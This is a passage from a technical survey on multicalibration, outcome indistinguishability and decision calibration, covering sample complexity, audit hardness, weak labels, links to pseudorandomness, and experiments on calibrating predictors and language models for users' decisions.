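At γ = 0.001, which still allows a bias of one percentage point on the specialist queries, plain calibration needs about 1 million examples and ordinary multicalibration needs about 1 billion.

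### Searching groups that nobody can list

The algorithms of Collina and colleagues and of Noarov and Roth go through the groups one by one, which is practical for 13 groups but not for, say, all small decision trees over a query's features. Theorists therefore often assume access to an empirical-risk-minimization (ERM) oracle, a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in a class. Given cases x₁, …, xₙ and weights u₁, …, uₙ, which may be negative, the oracle returns the rule h with the largest sum of uᵢh(xᵢ), where h(x) is 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else. With residuals as weights, the oracle performs the search step of an audit. Ordinary training software does this approximately, but an exact search is a form of agnostic learning and can be prohibitively slow for rich classes. Assuming an oracle lets theorists count the searches without counting the computation each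 one takes.

With such an oracle, Okoroafor's algorithm reaches a low ordinary error from about d/γ³ examples. The best earlier methods of this kind needed about 1/γ⁷, not counting the effect of class size. The error is a sum of absolute values, and writing it without them would require trying every combination of plus and minus signs over the predicted values. A grid of 101 values has 2^101 such combinations. Okoroafor's algorithm instead uses 256 fixed combinations, chosen so that at least one always detects at least a tenth of the total error.

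Using the oracle reduces computation but requires more data. For example, the class of rules that compare a weighted sum of 1,000 features with a cutoff has a VC dimension of 1,001. At γ = 0.01, a learner that could go through a finite approximation of this class would need about 11 million examples, while Okoroafor's algorithm needs about 1 billion. Okoroafor proves that, for some classes this rich, no learner making a polynomial number of oracle calls can do much better. These classes contain a few groups that would reveal the answer, among exponentially many random ones. For every query the learner makes, some random group fits at least as well as the revealing ones, and the oracle returns that random group. A polynomial number of calls can also be very large. The bound is about d/γ⁶, which is about a quadrillion in this example.

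### When auditing is intractable

A regulator who receives a finished predictor has to estimate its error. Okoroafor proves that this can be harder than learning a good predictor from scratch. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, for some classes on which ERM is fast, no efficient algorithm can estimate the ordinary error to within a certain constant factor. The regulator has to jointly choose a group and a sign for every predicted value, and this choice can encode Max-Cut, the hard problem of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A learner avoids this because it only has to produce one good predictor, not measure the error of an arbitrary one.

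The computation gets harder as the number of distinct predicted values grows. With m values, the regulator can try every combination of signs with 2^m oracle calls, which is 1,024 calls for ten values but about 10³⁰ for a hundred. For a hundred values, fewer than 400 calls give an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten, plus sampling error. The swap error is easier to compute, because the regulator can find the worst group at each value separately, with two calls per value. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error guarantees a low ordinary one. Estimating the swap error takes more data, about md/γ² examples by the known method, compared with (m + d)/γ² for the ordinary error.

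### Can cheaper labels replace clean ones?

All these figures count labeled examples, and for the operator, labeling a query means finding out whether its answer led to harm. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* shows that some audits can do without such labels. Suppose the operator has a sample of confirmed harms, a large log of unlabeled queries, and an estimate of the overall harm rate π. Then the average that an auditor c checks can be rewritten as

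E[c · (y − f)] = π · E[c | y = 1] − E[c · f].

The first average on the right can be computed from the confirmed harms alone, and the second from the unlabeled log alone. In the example of the constant 1% predictor, 55% of harms come from specialist queries, so the first average is 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055. Specialist queries make up a tenth of the log, so the second average is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The difference, 0.0045, is the same violation we would calculate with full labels.

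The method depends on π and on how well the confirmed harms represent all harms. If the operator had detected only a fifth of the harms and took π to be 0.2%, the estimated violation would fall to 0.0001 and the predictor would seem almost unbiased on specialist queries. A similar formula works without labeled cases, given two unlabeled samples that mix harmful and harmless cases in different, known proportions. It assumes that the harmful cases in one sample resemble those in the other, and that the harmless cases do too. Its estimates become noisy if the two proportions are close.

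In experiments on real data, estimates from weak labels could track those from clean labels. Predictors trained on weak labels were often less well calibrated, but correcting a trained predictor with weak labels could help even when it had been trained on clean ones. Weak labels can therefore help with auditing and patching, provided the operator has a reliable estimate of the base rate from another source.

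### Several properties at once

An operator may also want to predict how severe a harm would be, which takes more than one number. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study predictors that give several linked properties of an outcome, such as its mean and variance. Some of these properties, including variance, cannot be multicalibrated alone. Suppose two cases are equally common, and the outcome is always 1 in the first and always 2 in the second. The variance is zero within each case but 1/4 across both. If a predictor of variance alone must be calibrated on each case and on the whole population, it has to predict zero for both cases, which violates calibration on the whole population. Predicting the mean as well removes the conflict, because the two cases then receive different predictions and calibration no longer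 pools them.

Predicting k linked properties takes about 1/γ^(k+2) examples, and the matching upper bound uses a randomized predictor. Each added property multiplies the number of examples by about 1/γ because it adds a dimension to the grid of possible predictions. At γ = 0.01, predicting a quantile of the loss together with the average loss beyond it takes about 100 million examples. Predicting the mean, variance and skewness takes about 10 billion.

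## What does it mean that no efficient test can tell predictions from reality?

We can use a predictor f to simulate an outcome for each query x, choosing "harm" with probability f(x) and "no harm" otherwise. Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a chosen class can distinguish these simulated outcomes from real ones. Dwork and colleagues adapted the idea from cryptography and complexity theory, where an object counts as random enough if no efficient computation can distinguish it from a truly random one. For simple tests, the requirement coincides with multiaccuracy or multicalibration. It becomes stricter when the tests can also run the predictor on other cases or read its code.

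### The game

Draw a case x at random, and then draw its outcome in one of two ways. Either take the real outcome y, or simulate an outcome ỹ that is 1 with probability f(x). Pass the case and the outcome to a distinguisher A, an algorithm that outputs 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if every A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

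The quantity on the left is the distinguisher's advantage. If a fair coin decides whether the outcome is real or simulated, a distinguisher with advantage ε can identify the source with probability 1/2 + ε/2. Only the difference between how often it outputs 1 on real and on simulated outcomes matters, so an output of 1 doesn't mean that the predictor has passed or failed.

The earlier predictor, which assigns a 1% risk of harm to all 100,000 queries, can be tested with a distinguisher that outputs 1 for specialist queries that led to harm. This distinguisher outputs 1 for 0.55% of cases with real outcomes and 0.1% of cases with simulated ones, an advantage of 0.0045. If risk doesn't vary within each type of query, the best possible distinguisher also outputs 1 for routine queries that did no harm, which doubles the advantage to 0.009. Even this distinguisher correctly identifies a single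 outcome as real or simulated only 50.45% of the time.

The same error is easy to detect in a batch. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 whenever a batch of 1,000 queries includes at least three specialist harms. It outputs 1 for about 91% of real batches and 8% of simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues limit this effect with a standard argument from cryptography. Take a batch of m cases and replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, one at a time. If this changes how often the distinguisher outputs 1, some step must account for at least 1/m of the change, and that step yields a distinguisher for single cases. A single-case tolerance of 0.0001 is therefore enough to keep the advantage on batches of 1,000 below 0.1, provided the single-case distinguishers can fill in the rest of the batch themselves.

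### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues define four versions of the standard, which differ in how much the distinguisher can learn about the predictor. Their example is a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival.

| Level | What the board receives | Equivalent standard |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Patient files, with real or simulated outcomes | Multiaccuracy |
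| Sample access | The same, plus the prediction for each patient | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | The same, plus the ability to run the program on any other patient, real or invented | None of the earlier ones |
| Code access | The program itself | None of the earlier ones |

The equivalences follow from a short calculation. For a given case, the real outcome is 1 with probability p*(x) and the simulated one with probability f(x). Changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes the distinguisher's output by A(x, 1) − A(x, 0). The advantage is therefore the absolute value of

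E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) · (y − f(x))].

The first factor lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on x, so it is an auditor of the kind that defines multiaccuracy. Conversely, we can turn any auditor c into a randomized distinguisher that outputs 1 with probability (1 + c(x))/2 when the outcome is 1 and (1 − c(x))/2 when the outcome is 0. The difference between these probabilities is c(x), so the distinguisher's advantage equals the violation the auditor finds, and the tolerances ε and γ are the same.

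With sample access, the distinguisher also receives the prediction f(x), the auditor becomes c(x, f(x)), and the same calculation gives multicalibration. If the distinguisher receives the prediction and the outcome but not the case x, the condition reduces to ordinary calibration. Gopalan and Hu express this by requiring the pairs (f(x), y) and (f(x), ỹ) to have identical distributions.

Dwork and colleagues prove the equivalences for groups instead of auditors, and smaller groups again need a smaller tolerance. Limiting the bias to α in every group that contains at least a fraction μ of the cases takes a tolerance of ε = αμ, and multicalibration with m prediction levels takes α²μ/m. With α = μ = 0.1 and ten levels, the tolerances are 0.01 and 0.0001.

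### What queries add

Querying the predictor helps a distinguisher mainly when it can choose queries to fit the case it receives. If it must make its queries beforehand and can keep t bits of notes on the answers, a class of sample-access distinguishers can match it by including one version for each of the 2^t possible notes.

For example, suppose that half of the specialist queries carry a 1% risk and half a 10% risk, depending on their content. The predictor assigns the correct risk to plainly worded queries but assigns 5.5% to all oddly worded ones. Its average for the oddly worded queries is correct, so a distinguisher that can't assess the queries itself finds nothing wrong. With oracle access, a distinguisher can rewrite an oddly worded query in plain words and run the predictor on the new version. The prediction for the plain version is accurate, so it shows whether 5.5% was too high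 or too low.

Courts in the United States often use risk scores. Dwork and colleagues conclude from the difference between the levels that auditors should at least be able to run the algorithms that produce such scores, because a record of past predictions supports only weaker tests.

### How large such predictors can get

Every distinguisher acts as an auditor, so the audit-and-patch procedure for multicalibration works at all four levels. When distinguishers have oracle access to the predictor, Dwork and colleagues run them on the current version and patch it until no distinguisher succeeds. This avoids the apparent circularity of needing the finished predictor in order to build it.

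A predictor that starts at 1/2 everywhere has an average squared distance of at most 1/4 from p*, and each patch lowers this by more than ε², so at ε = 0.1 the process ends within 25 patches. With sample access, each patch adds two copies of a distinguisher and some arithmetic, so the final predictor is at most about 75 times as large as one distinguisher. With oracle access, each query inside a patch needs its own copy of the current predictor. Even with one query per distinguisher, a patch can triple the predictor's size, so 25 patches can multiply it by about 850 billion. With code access, when the distinguishers can grow polynomially with the length of the predictor's code, the bound on the predictor's size is doubly exponential in 1/ε². None of these bounds depends on how complex reality is.

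Dwork and colleagues also show that some of this growth is unavoidable. Their proof uses cliques, which are sets of people in a network who all know one another. The fastest known methods for counting cliques of k people among n take time that grows like n raised to a multiple of k. But anyone who has the right counts for k − 1 can quickly compute the count for k by adding up the number of cliques of k − 1 people among each person's acquaintances and dividing the total by k. In a network of four people who all know one another, each person has three acquaintances, who form three pairs. The number of triangles is therefore four times three, divided by three, which is four.

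In the construction, a case consists of a network and a clique size, and the outcome is a bit computed from the number of cliques of that size. One distinguisher checks the smallest size directly. For every larger size, a distinguisher queries the predictor for the counts at the next smaller size and uses them to check the outcome. An additional step corrects the predictor's occasional errors. Every distinguisher is fast, but a predictor that passes them all must be able to count the largest cliques. The tolerance is 1/(100k), where k is the maximum clique size, so doubling k halves the tolerance and roughly squares the predictor's running time. If clique counting is as hard as it seems, a predictor may therefore have to be vastly more complex than the tests it passes. With sample access, by contrast, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² always suffices for distinguishers of size s.

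### Passing every test and being wrong on every case

Suppose that the true probability is 1 for half of all cases and 0 for the rest, and that a pseudorandom function determines which. This function computes a bit from the case and a secret key, and no efficient algorithm that lacks the key can tell its values from coin tosses. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to every case simulates outcomes by tossing a fair coin, so an efficient distinguisher that could tell them from real outcomes would break the pseudorandom function. Running the predictor or reading its code doesn't help the distinguisher, since the predictor always returns 1/2. The predictor therefore passes at all four levels, even though each of its predictions is off by 1/2. Dwork and colleagues argue that it is still the best feasible account of such a world for an observer with limited computing power.

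The predictor passes every efficient test that someone could devise without the key, but it fails an efficient test that has the key written into it. That test outputs 1 whenever the outcome matches the function, which happens always for real outcomes and half the time for simulated ones, an advantage of 1/2. The predictor could pass every efficient test only if reality were more complex than any program in the class, as it would be if a coin toss had settled each outcome in advance.

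No test could do better than the program with the key. Hu and colleagues note that a distinguisher's advantage never exceeds the average gap between f(x) and p*(x), and that the best distinguisher's advantage equals this gap if the class includes every possible distinguisher. An operator who restricts the class to efficient tests therefore gives up knowing the size of the gap.

Dwork and colleagues considered a stricter standard that compares the predictions themselves with the true probabilities. The distinguisher receives a case, its real outcome, and either p*(x) or f(x). A simple distinguisher can then rule out the constant predictor of 1/2. It outputs 0 with a probability equal to the gap between the outcome and the number it receives, so it always outputs 1 with p* but only half the time with the constant predictor. When the true probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, passing this one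 test requires a predictor close to p*, which may be impossible to learn. Nobody could run the test on real data either, since nobody observes p*.

### Links to pseudorandomness

Researchers who study pseudorandomness usually look for a simple deterministic object that can stand in for a random one. Dwork and colleagues observe that outcome indistinguishability does the reverse, using a simple random model to stand in for a reality that may be deterministic and very complex.

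*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) identifies the no-access version with the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009. For any function and any size s, the lemma gives a simulator of size about s/ε² that passes all tests of size up to s. The simulator is larger than the tests, and several results suggested that it had to be. Dwork, Lin and colleagues used one of these results in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) to argue against small predictors that pass all polynomial-size tests.

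*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gets around this barrier by letting the simulator's size depend on the function. For every yes-or-no function of n bits, there is some s for which a simulator of size s passes all tests of size up to s^100, with ε = 1/10. If a simulator fails one of these tests, the test can be used to patch it, which makes it bigger but closer to the function. This can happen only about 1/ε² times, so eventually a simulator passes all the tests for its size. The result was implicit in the earlier construction for code access. It is of theoretical interest only, since s could be as large as n raised to the power 10^300.

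Graph theory also offers a close parallel. Each pair of vertices is a case, and the outcome is whether an edge joins them. A predictor that assigns one probability to all pairs between two parts of the graph is then a summary of the graph. Dwork, Lin and colleagues show that multiaccurate summaries correspond to Frieze and Kannan's weak form of regularity. A stricter version of multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which splits any large dense graph into a limited number of parts with random-looking edges between most pairs of parts.

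Multicalibration also strengthens Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, which shows that if simple programs often get a function wrong, there is a sizable set of inputs on which the function looks like a coin toss to them. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) finds many such sets, spread over the pieces of a simple partition of the inputs. If simple programs can't distinguish the function from a predictor that always gives 1/2, the hard set includes every input.

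### An unfalsified hypothesis?

Dwork and colleagues compare an outcome-indistinguishable predictor to a scientific hypothesis that observation cannot falsify. The comparison has some merit, because each distinguisher is an attempt to refute the predictor, and a predictor that ignores a pattern the class of distinguishers can detect will fail. Gopalan and Hu make a milder claim, that calibration makes a predictor a plausible explanation of the data.

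But a predictor can pass these tests without having found the mechanism behind the outcomes. The patching procedure corrects each error that a distinguisher finds, and it succeeds whatever reality is like. Passing a test is weaker evidence for a hypothesis that we could have adjusted to fit any world than for one that yielded a risky prediction in advance. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

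Dwork and colleagues cite a more extreme warning from forecasting theory, Sandroni's 2003 theorem about tests that compare a sequence of forecasts with what happened. If forecasters who know the true probabilities are likely to pass such a test whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows nothing about them also has a strategy that is likely to pass. Outcome indistinguishability is harder to satisfy without this knowledge, because the distinguisher compares the predictor with the actual world, not with every possible one.

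Incompatible hypotheses can also pass the same tests. In the pseudorandom world, both p* and the predictor of 1/2 pass, although they disagree on every case. If someone discovers the key and proposes p* as a rival, they can check the prediction of 1/2 on the cases to which p* assigns 1, and the outcomes there refute it. The reconciliation method of Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein works this way. Whether a predictor remains unfalsified therefore depends partly on which rivals people have thought of.

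What this guarantee means also depends on what the records contain. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies almost every person uniquely but doesn't determine whether that person will repay a loan. If the operator later adds useful information to the records, such as who sent each query, new distinguishers can use it, and patching can resume from the existing predictor. The limit on the total number of patches still holds, so a long series of such additions must eventually bring the predictor close to p* or stop making much difference.

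The comparison with science is weakest for experiments. A distinguisher with oracle access can get the predictor's output for an invented case, but not the outcome that would occur in reality. A scientist can often create the case and observe the result. Passing tests on recorded outcomes therefore gives little support to claims about actions that nobody has taken.

### Running the test on data

An operator can play the game without knowing p*, because simulated outcomes are easy to generate and real ones come from the records. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) presents a statistical test that in effect checks a finished classifier against a distinguisher trained on held-out data, including when outcomes have more than two categories. As with any audit, finding no error may only mean that the distinguisher was too weak.

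Checking a finished predictor takes much less data than building one. Ignoring constants, log|𝒜|/ε² examples are enough to estimate the advantage of every distinguisher in a class 𝒜. For 63 million distinguishers and ε = 0.01, that is about 180,000. Building a predictor with fresh examples for every patch could take 1.8 billion examples.

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of data a learner needs, but only if it concerns the cases that the distinguishers examine. Suppose an operator knows that routine queries never cause harm but knows nothing about specialist ones. If the distinguishers examine only routine queries, a predictor that assigns them zero passes without any data. If they examine only specialist queries, this knowledge doesn't help. Hu and colleagues capture this interaction with metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of representatives needed to approximate a class. They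 assume that the distribution of cases is known and that p* belongs to a known class. The representatives can be predictors, with two counted as close if no distinguisher separates them, or distinguishers, with two counted as close if they behave alike on every possible predictor. They prove that either count determines how many examples a learner needs, up to factors that depend on ε.

If p* may lie outside the known class, the goal is instead to do nearly as well as the best predictor in the class. This can take far more examples than when p* is known to be in the class. That is unusual, because in standard learning problems the same measure of the class's richness determines how much data is needed whether or not the class contains p*.

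### What a world model gains

An operator can use an outcome-indistinguishable world model to answer "how many" questions by simulation. Suppose the operator wants to know how many harms would follow from the specialist queries that a proposed filter lets through. If the class contains a distinguisher that selects those queries and checks for harm, the expected number of harms in simulation differs from the expected number in reality by at most ε times the total number of queries. With ε = 0.0001 and 100,000 queries, the difference is at most 10 harms.

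World models must also predict more than yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for outcomes that are numbers, categories or lists of numbers. It works on cases that arrive one at a time, and its total error over T cases grows in proportion to √T, the best possible rate. The same definition can apply to language models, with whole texts as outcomes.

As with multicalibration, the guarantee is weak for rare cases. If one query in a million is a type that always leads to harm, a predictor could assign that type zero risk and still pass with ε = 0.0001. Predictions also can't be tested without outcomes. If the operator withholds an answer, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm, and a statement about the next 50 years has no outcome yet.

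People with more knowledge or computing power than the chosen tests use can also exploit a predictor that passes them. Suppose an answer causes harm exactly when a secret keyed function of the query's text falls in a fixed 1% of its possible values. A predictor that assigns a 1% risk to every query passes any efficient test that doesn't use the key. Someone who has the key can send only queries whose answers cause harm, and the predictor will still assign each one a 1% risk.

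## How much calibration does a user's decision need?

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether the chance of rain is above some threshold. Decision calibration therefore requires predictions to be right on average among the cases that lead to each action. When there are many possible outcomes but few actions, it needs far less data than full calibration.

### Acting on the prediction alone

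Suppose a user suffers a loss ℓ(a, y) when she takes action a and the outcome is y. If she trusts a prediction v, she expects action a to cost her

(1 − v) · ℓ(a, 0) + v · ℓ(a, 1),

and she picks the action for which this is lowest. Economists call that action her best response to v.

Gopalan and Hu proved that no rule based on a calibrated prediction alone does better than choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under that prediction. Let q be the share of cases with prediction v in which the outcome is 1. A rule that uses only v takes the same action a in all these cases, so its average loss is (1 − q) · ℓ(a, 0) + q · ℓ(a, 1). (If the rule picks actions at random, its expected loss is an average of such losses.) Calibration means that q = v, so each action's average loss equals the loss the user expected, and the action with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest average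 loss.

Conversely, if best response is optimal for every possible loss, the predictor is calibrated. Suppose a user announces a number a and loses (a − y)². Her best response to v is to announce v, but the best number is q, which would lower her average loss by (v − q)². Since best response is optimal for this loss too, v = q.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two benefits "no surprises", meaning the user's loss is what she expected, and "no regrets", meaning no other rule would have been better.

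### Decision calibration and its two guarantees

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, asked how to keep these benefits without full calibration. They start from a declared set of losses that users might have. A predictor is decision calibrated for this set if, for every loss ℓ in it and every rule δ that is the best response for some loss in it,

E[ℓ(δ(f(x)), ỹ)] = E[ℓ(δ(f(x)), y)].

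Here ỹ is again an outcome simulated from f(x), so this is outcome indistinguishability with the users' losses as the only tests.

The first guarantee follows if δ is the user's own best-response rule. She can compute the left side from the predictions alone, so she knows her average loss before she sees any outcomes. This is useful to a hospital that never learns what happened to some of its patients.

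The second guarantee is that she can't gain by acting as if she had another loss from the set. Let δ be her own best-response rule and δ′ the rule for the other loss. Write S for her average loss with simulated outcomes and R for her average loss with real ones. Then

R(δ) = S(δ) ≤ S(δ′) = R(δ′).

Decision calibration gives both equalities. The inequality holds because δ minimizes the simulated loss at every prediction.

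For yes-or-no outcomes, the two sides of the definition agree whenever the predictions are unbiased among the cases that lead to each action. A user with two actions therefore needs only two averages to be right, however many different probabilities the predictor returns. But if the declared set contains every two-action loss, the user may switch actions at any probability, so the predictions must be unbiased above every threshold. A lemma of Zhao and colleagues implies that this is equivalent to full calibration. Exact decision calibration for yes-or-no outcomes is therefore easier than full calibration only if the set of losses is small.

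### One forecaster, three users

Consider three users who trust Hu and Wu's forecaster, whose announcements of 40% and 60% really mean 20% and 80%, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2:

- Ana gains 1 if she carries an umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and nothing otherwise. She carries it when the forecast is at least 50%.
- Ben loses 0.3 if he carries an umbrella on a dry day and 0.7 if he is caught without one. He carries it when the forecast is at least 30%.
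- Cleo can bet on rain or on dry weather and win 1 if she is right, or she can take a sure payment of slightly more than 0.6.

| User | Action at 40% / at 60% | Best action at 40% / at 60% | Average cost of trusting the forecast | Is the user's estimate right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Leave / carry | Leave / carry | 0 | No: she expects to be right on 60% of days and is right on 80% |
| Ben | Carry / carry | Leave / carry | 0.05 | Yes: he expects to lose 0.15 and does |
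| Cleo | Payment / payment | Bet on dry / bet on rain | Almost 0.2 | Yes: the payment is certain |

The miscalibration does not harm Ana, but it raises Ben's average loss from 0.10 to 0.15 and loses Cleo a quarter of what she could have won. Yet the forecaster is decision calibrated for Ben's loss alone and for Cleo's alone, and not for Ana's. Ben and Cleo each take the same action every day, so decision calibration for either of them only requires the average forecast over all days to be right, which it is.

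Decision calibration for a single loss can therefore guarantee very little. If the declared set contains both Ana's loss and Ben's, the forecaster is not decision calibrated, and Ben would gain by following Ana's rule. The second guarantee is useful only if the provider declares a rich set of losses.

### Many outcomes and few actions

Decision calibration has the largest advantage over full calibration when the outcome can fall into many classes, such as diagnoses. A prediction is a list of probabilities, one per class. Full calibration, which Zhao and colleagues call distribution calibration, requires that among all cases given the same list, each class occurs exactly as often as the list predicts. Even with every probability rounded to a multiple of 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists for seven classes and about 3 × 10²³ for a thousand. No dataset could contain enough cases for each list.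 *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that the most common metric therefore checks only the probability of the most likely class. Zhao and colleagues show that this weaker check protects only users who either report that class or abstain.

A user with K actions divides the possible lists into K regions, one for each action. The expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities, so the boundaries between regions are flat. Zhao and colleagues prove that a predictor is decision calibrated for all K-action losses, up to a tolerance ε, exactly when every such division satisfies

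Σₐ ‖E[(y − f(x)) · 1{f(x) is in region a}]‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is a vector with 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, 1{…} is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The tolerance is relative to the size of the losses.

Flat boundaries are simple enough that one sample is enough to check all the divisions at once. With C classes and K actions, this takes about K³C²/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For seven classes, three actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 130,000 examples. For a thousand classes, it is about 2.7 billion, which is large but far below 10²³.

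For a user choosing among K actions, decision calibration is as good as full calibration. She can replace each prediction with the average prediction over all cases where she would take the same action. The new predictions have at most K different values and are fully calibrated. They also lead to the same actions, because an action that is best under each of several predictions is best under their average.

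The algorithm is another version of audit-and-patch. In each round, it finds the division into K regions with the largest total bias and adds to each prediction the average residual in its region. It stops when that total is at most ε, after at most about K/ε² rounds. Searching over sharp boundaries is hard, so in practice Zhao and colleagues let each case belong partly to several regions and search by gradient descent.

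### Experiments on images, weather and text

In their 2021 experiments, Zhao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses, using a network with about 90% accuracy. They drew 500 random loss functions with three actions each and compared the loss a user would expect with the loss she would suffer. About five patches reduced both the average and the worst gap between the two, and did so by more than Dirichlet calibration, an existing method. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. Decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that users could estimate their losses better. In one example, a hospital deciding whether to treat had generally suffered much larger losses than it expected, and the patches almost closed that gap.

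The experiment on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, used 40,000 images for patching and 10,000 for testing. The method still helped with 1,000 classes, but less, and it was more prone to overfitting. The worst-case bound would require billions of images here, so the evidence for this result comes from the test set rather than the theorem.

A forecast's score can also be a poor guide to its value for decisions. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) used decision calibration to compare a machine-learning weather model with a classical physics-based one. Some differences appeared only when they looked at decisions, and the models' ranking could change even between similar tasks.

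Language models often express their forecasts in prose. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts on related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, in two steps. First they sampled many answers to each question, had another model summarize them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a reader of the text gave to the correct answer. The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and its accuracy was similar. The improvement in calibration carried over to biomedical questions and to biographies.

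*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) keeps numerical confidence but scores it by the expected utility of acting on it, relative to the expected utility an oracle would achieve. Estimating confidence from a model's internal activations improved this score for six language models, while calibration error stayed low. The tasks included multiple-choice questions and calls to software tools.

### How much can any user lose?

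A provider may not know its users' losses well enough to specify them. Several measures instead cover every user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares users who trust the forecasts with users who receive the same fixed forecast every time. A user's regret is how much they would gain by switching to the best fixed forecast, which is the base rate, and the U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user. The paper gives an algorithm that keeps every user's total regret over T forecasts to the order of √T. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that some users' regret can be kept even lower, and asks whether one algorithm can achieve the best possible rate for each user's loss function.

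Forecasts that serve users as well as the base rate would can still leave them with avoidable losses. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who announces 25% on half the days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always does. The forecaster's U-calibration error is zero. But a user who trusts these forecasts, and who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet, will carry one every day, at an average loss of 0.05. She would lose nothing if she knew that "25%" meant no rain.

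Hu and Wu's own measure, the calibration decision loss (CDL), counts this cost. It is the most that any user loses by trusting the predictions instead of responding to the actual frequencies behind them. For the forecaster with three users it is 0.2, and Cleo comes as close to that as we like if her sure payment is close enough to 0.6. In general,

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

If every forecast is 50% and it rains on 51% of days, the ECE is 0.01 and a user whose threshold is at 50% can lose 0.02. If forecasts are instead spread evenly and each is one percentage point too high, the ECE is still 0.01, but the CDL is only about 0.0001. The error changes a user's decision only when their threshold falls between the forecast and the true frequency, which happens in about 1% of cases for any given threshold.

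Swap regret, a weaker measure for a given decision, is how much a user would gain by replacing every instance of one action with another. Cleo has none, because betting on rain every day would win only half the time. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains that swap regret applies the same replacement to all forecasts that lead to the same action, whereas the stronger notion allows a different replacement for each forecast. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, prove that if a predictor is decision calibrated up to ε, a user with |A| actions has a swap regret of at most 2L|A|ε, where L is the rate at which her payoffs change with the outcome. The difference between the two notions disappears in the worst case over all decisions, because a decision can include near-copies of an action, one for each forecast.

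### Estimating the loss from data

Nobody can estimate the CDL from a finite sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, describe a perfectly calibrated predictor whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The predictions in any sample are all different, so a rule chosen in hindsight can map each one to the outcome that followed. The sample CDL is therefore at least 1/9 at any sample size, although the true CDL is zero.

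One solution is to compare trusting the predictions with only a limited set of rules. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues allow only corrections from a chosen family and show that about d/ε² examples are enough to estimate the resulting loss to within ε, where d is the VC dimension of the yes-or-no rules we get by thresholding the corrections. This dimension is 1 for corrections that preserve the order of the predictions, but it is infinite for corrections that are only required to vary smoothly, and no finite sample is enough for those.

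They also prove a guarantee for pool adjacent violators, a method statisticians have used since the 1950s. It sorts cases by prediction, starts from the actual outcomes, and averages neighboring values that are out of order until all are in order. Given enough data, the result is nearly as good as the best order-preserving correction for every bounded proper loss at once.

But order-preserving corrections can miss part of the avoidable loss. Suppose a forecaster announces a 10% and a 30% chance of rain equally often, but it rains on 30% of the "10%" days and 10% of the "30%" days. A user who loses 0.2 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.8 by getting wet has an average loss of 0.21 if she trusts the forecasts. Reversing them would reduce her loss to 0.11, but the best order-preserving correction merges them and reduces it only to 0.16. A measure restricted to these corrections therefore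 counts only half of the avoidable loss.

Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the possible rules and change what the user does. The user randomly rounds each prediction up or down to a multiple of 1/m, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the prediction, and then takes the best response to the rounded value. Their measure, soft-binned CDL, sets m so that the rounding error and the measured error are about equal. If the measure is α, a user who rounds this way has a swap regret of at most 4α, whatever decision she faces.

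| Measure | What a low value guarantees | Can it be estimated from T cases? |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | Trusting the predictions is about as good as knowing the base rate, or better | Yes, and it is fast to compute |
| CDL | No rule based on the predictions is much better than trusting them | No |
| CDL for order-preserving corrections | No order-preserving correction helps much | Yes, with an error of about 1/√T |
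| Binned ECE | Low swap regret for users who round | Yes, with an error of about 1/T^(1/3) |
| Soft-binned CDL | Low swap regret for users who round | Yes, with an error of about 1/√T times a logarithmic factor |

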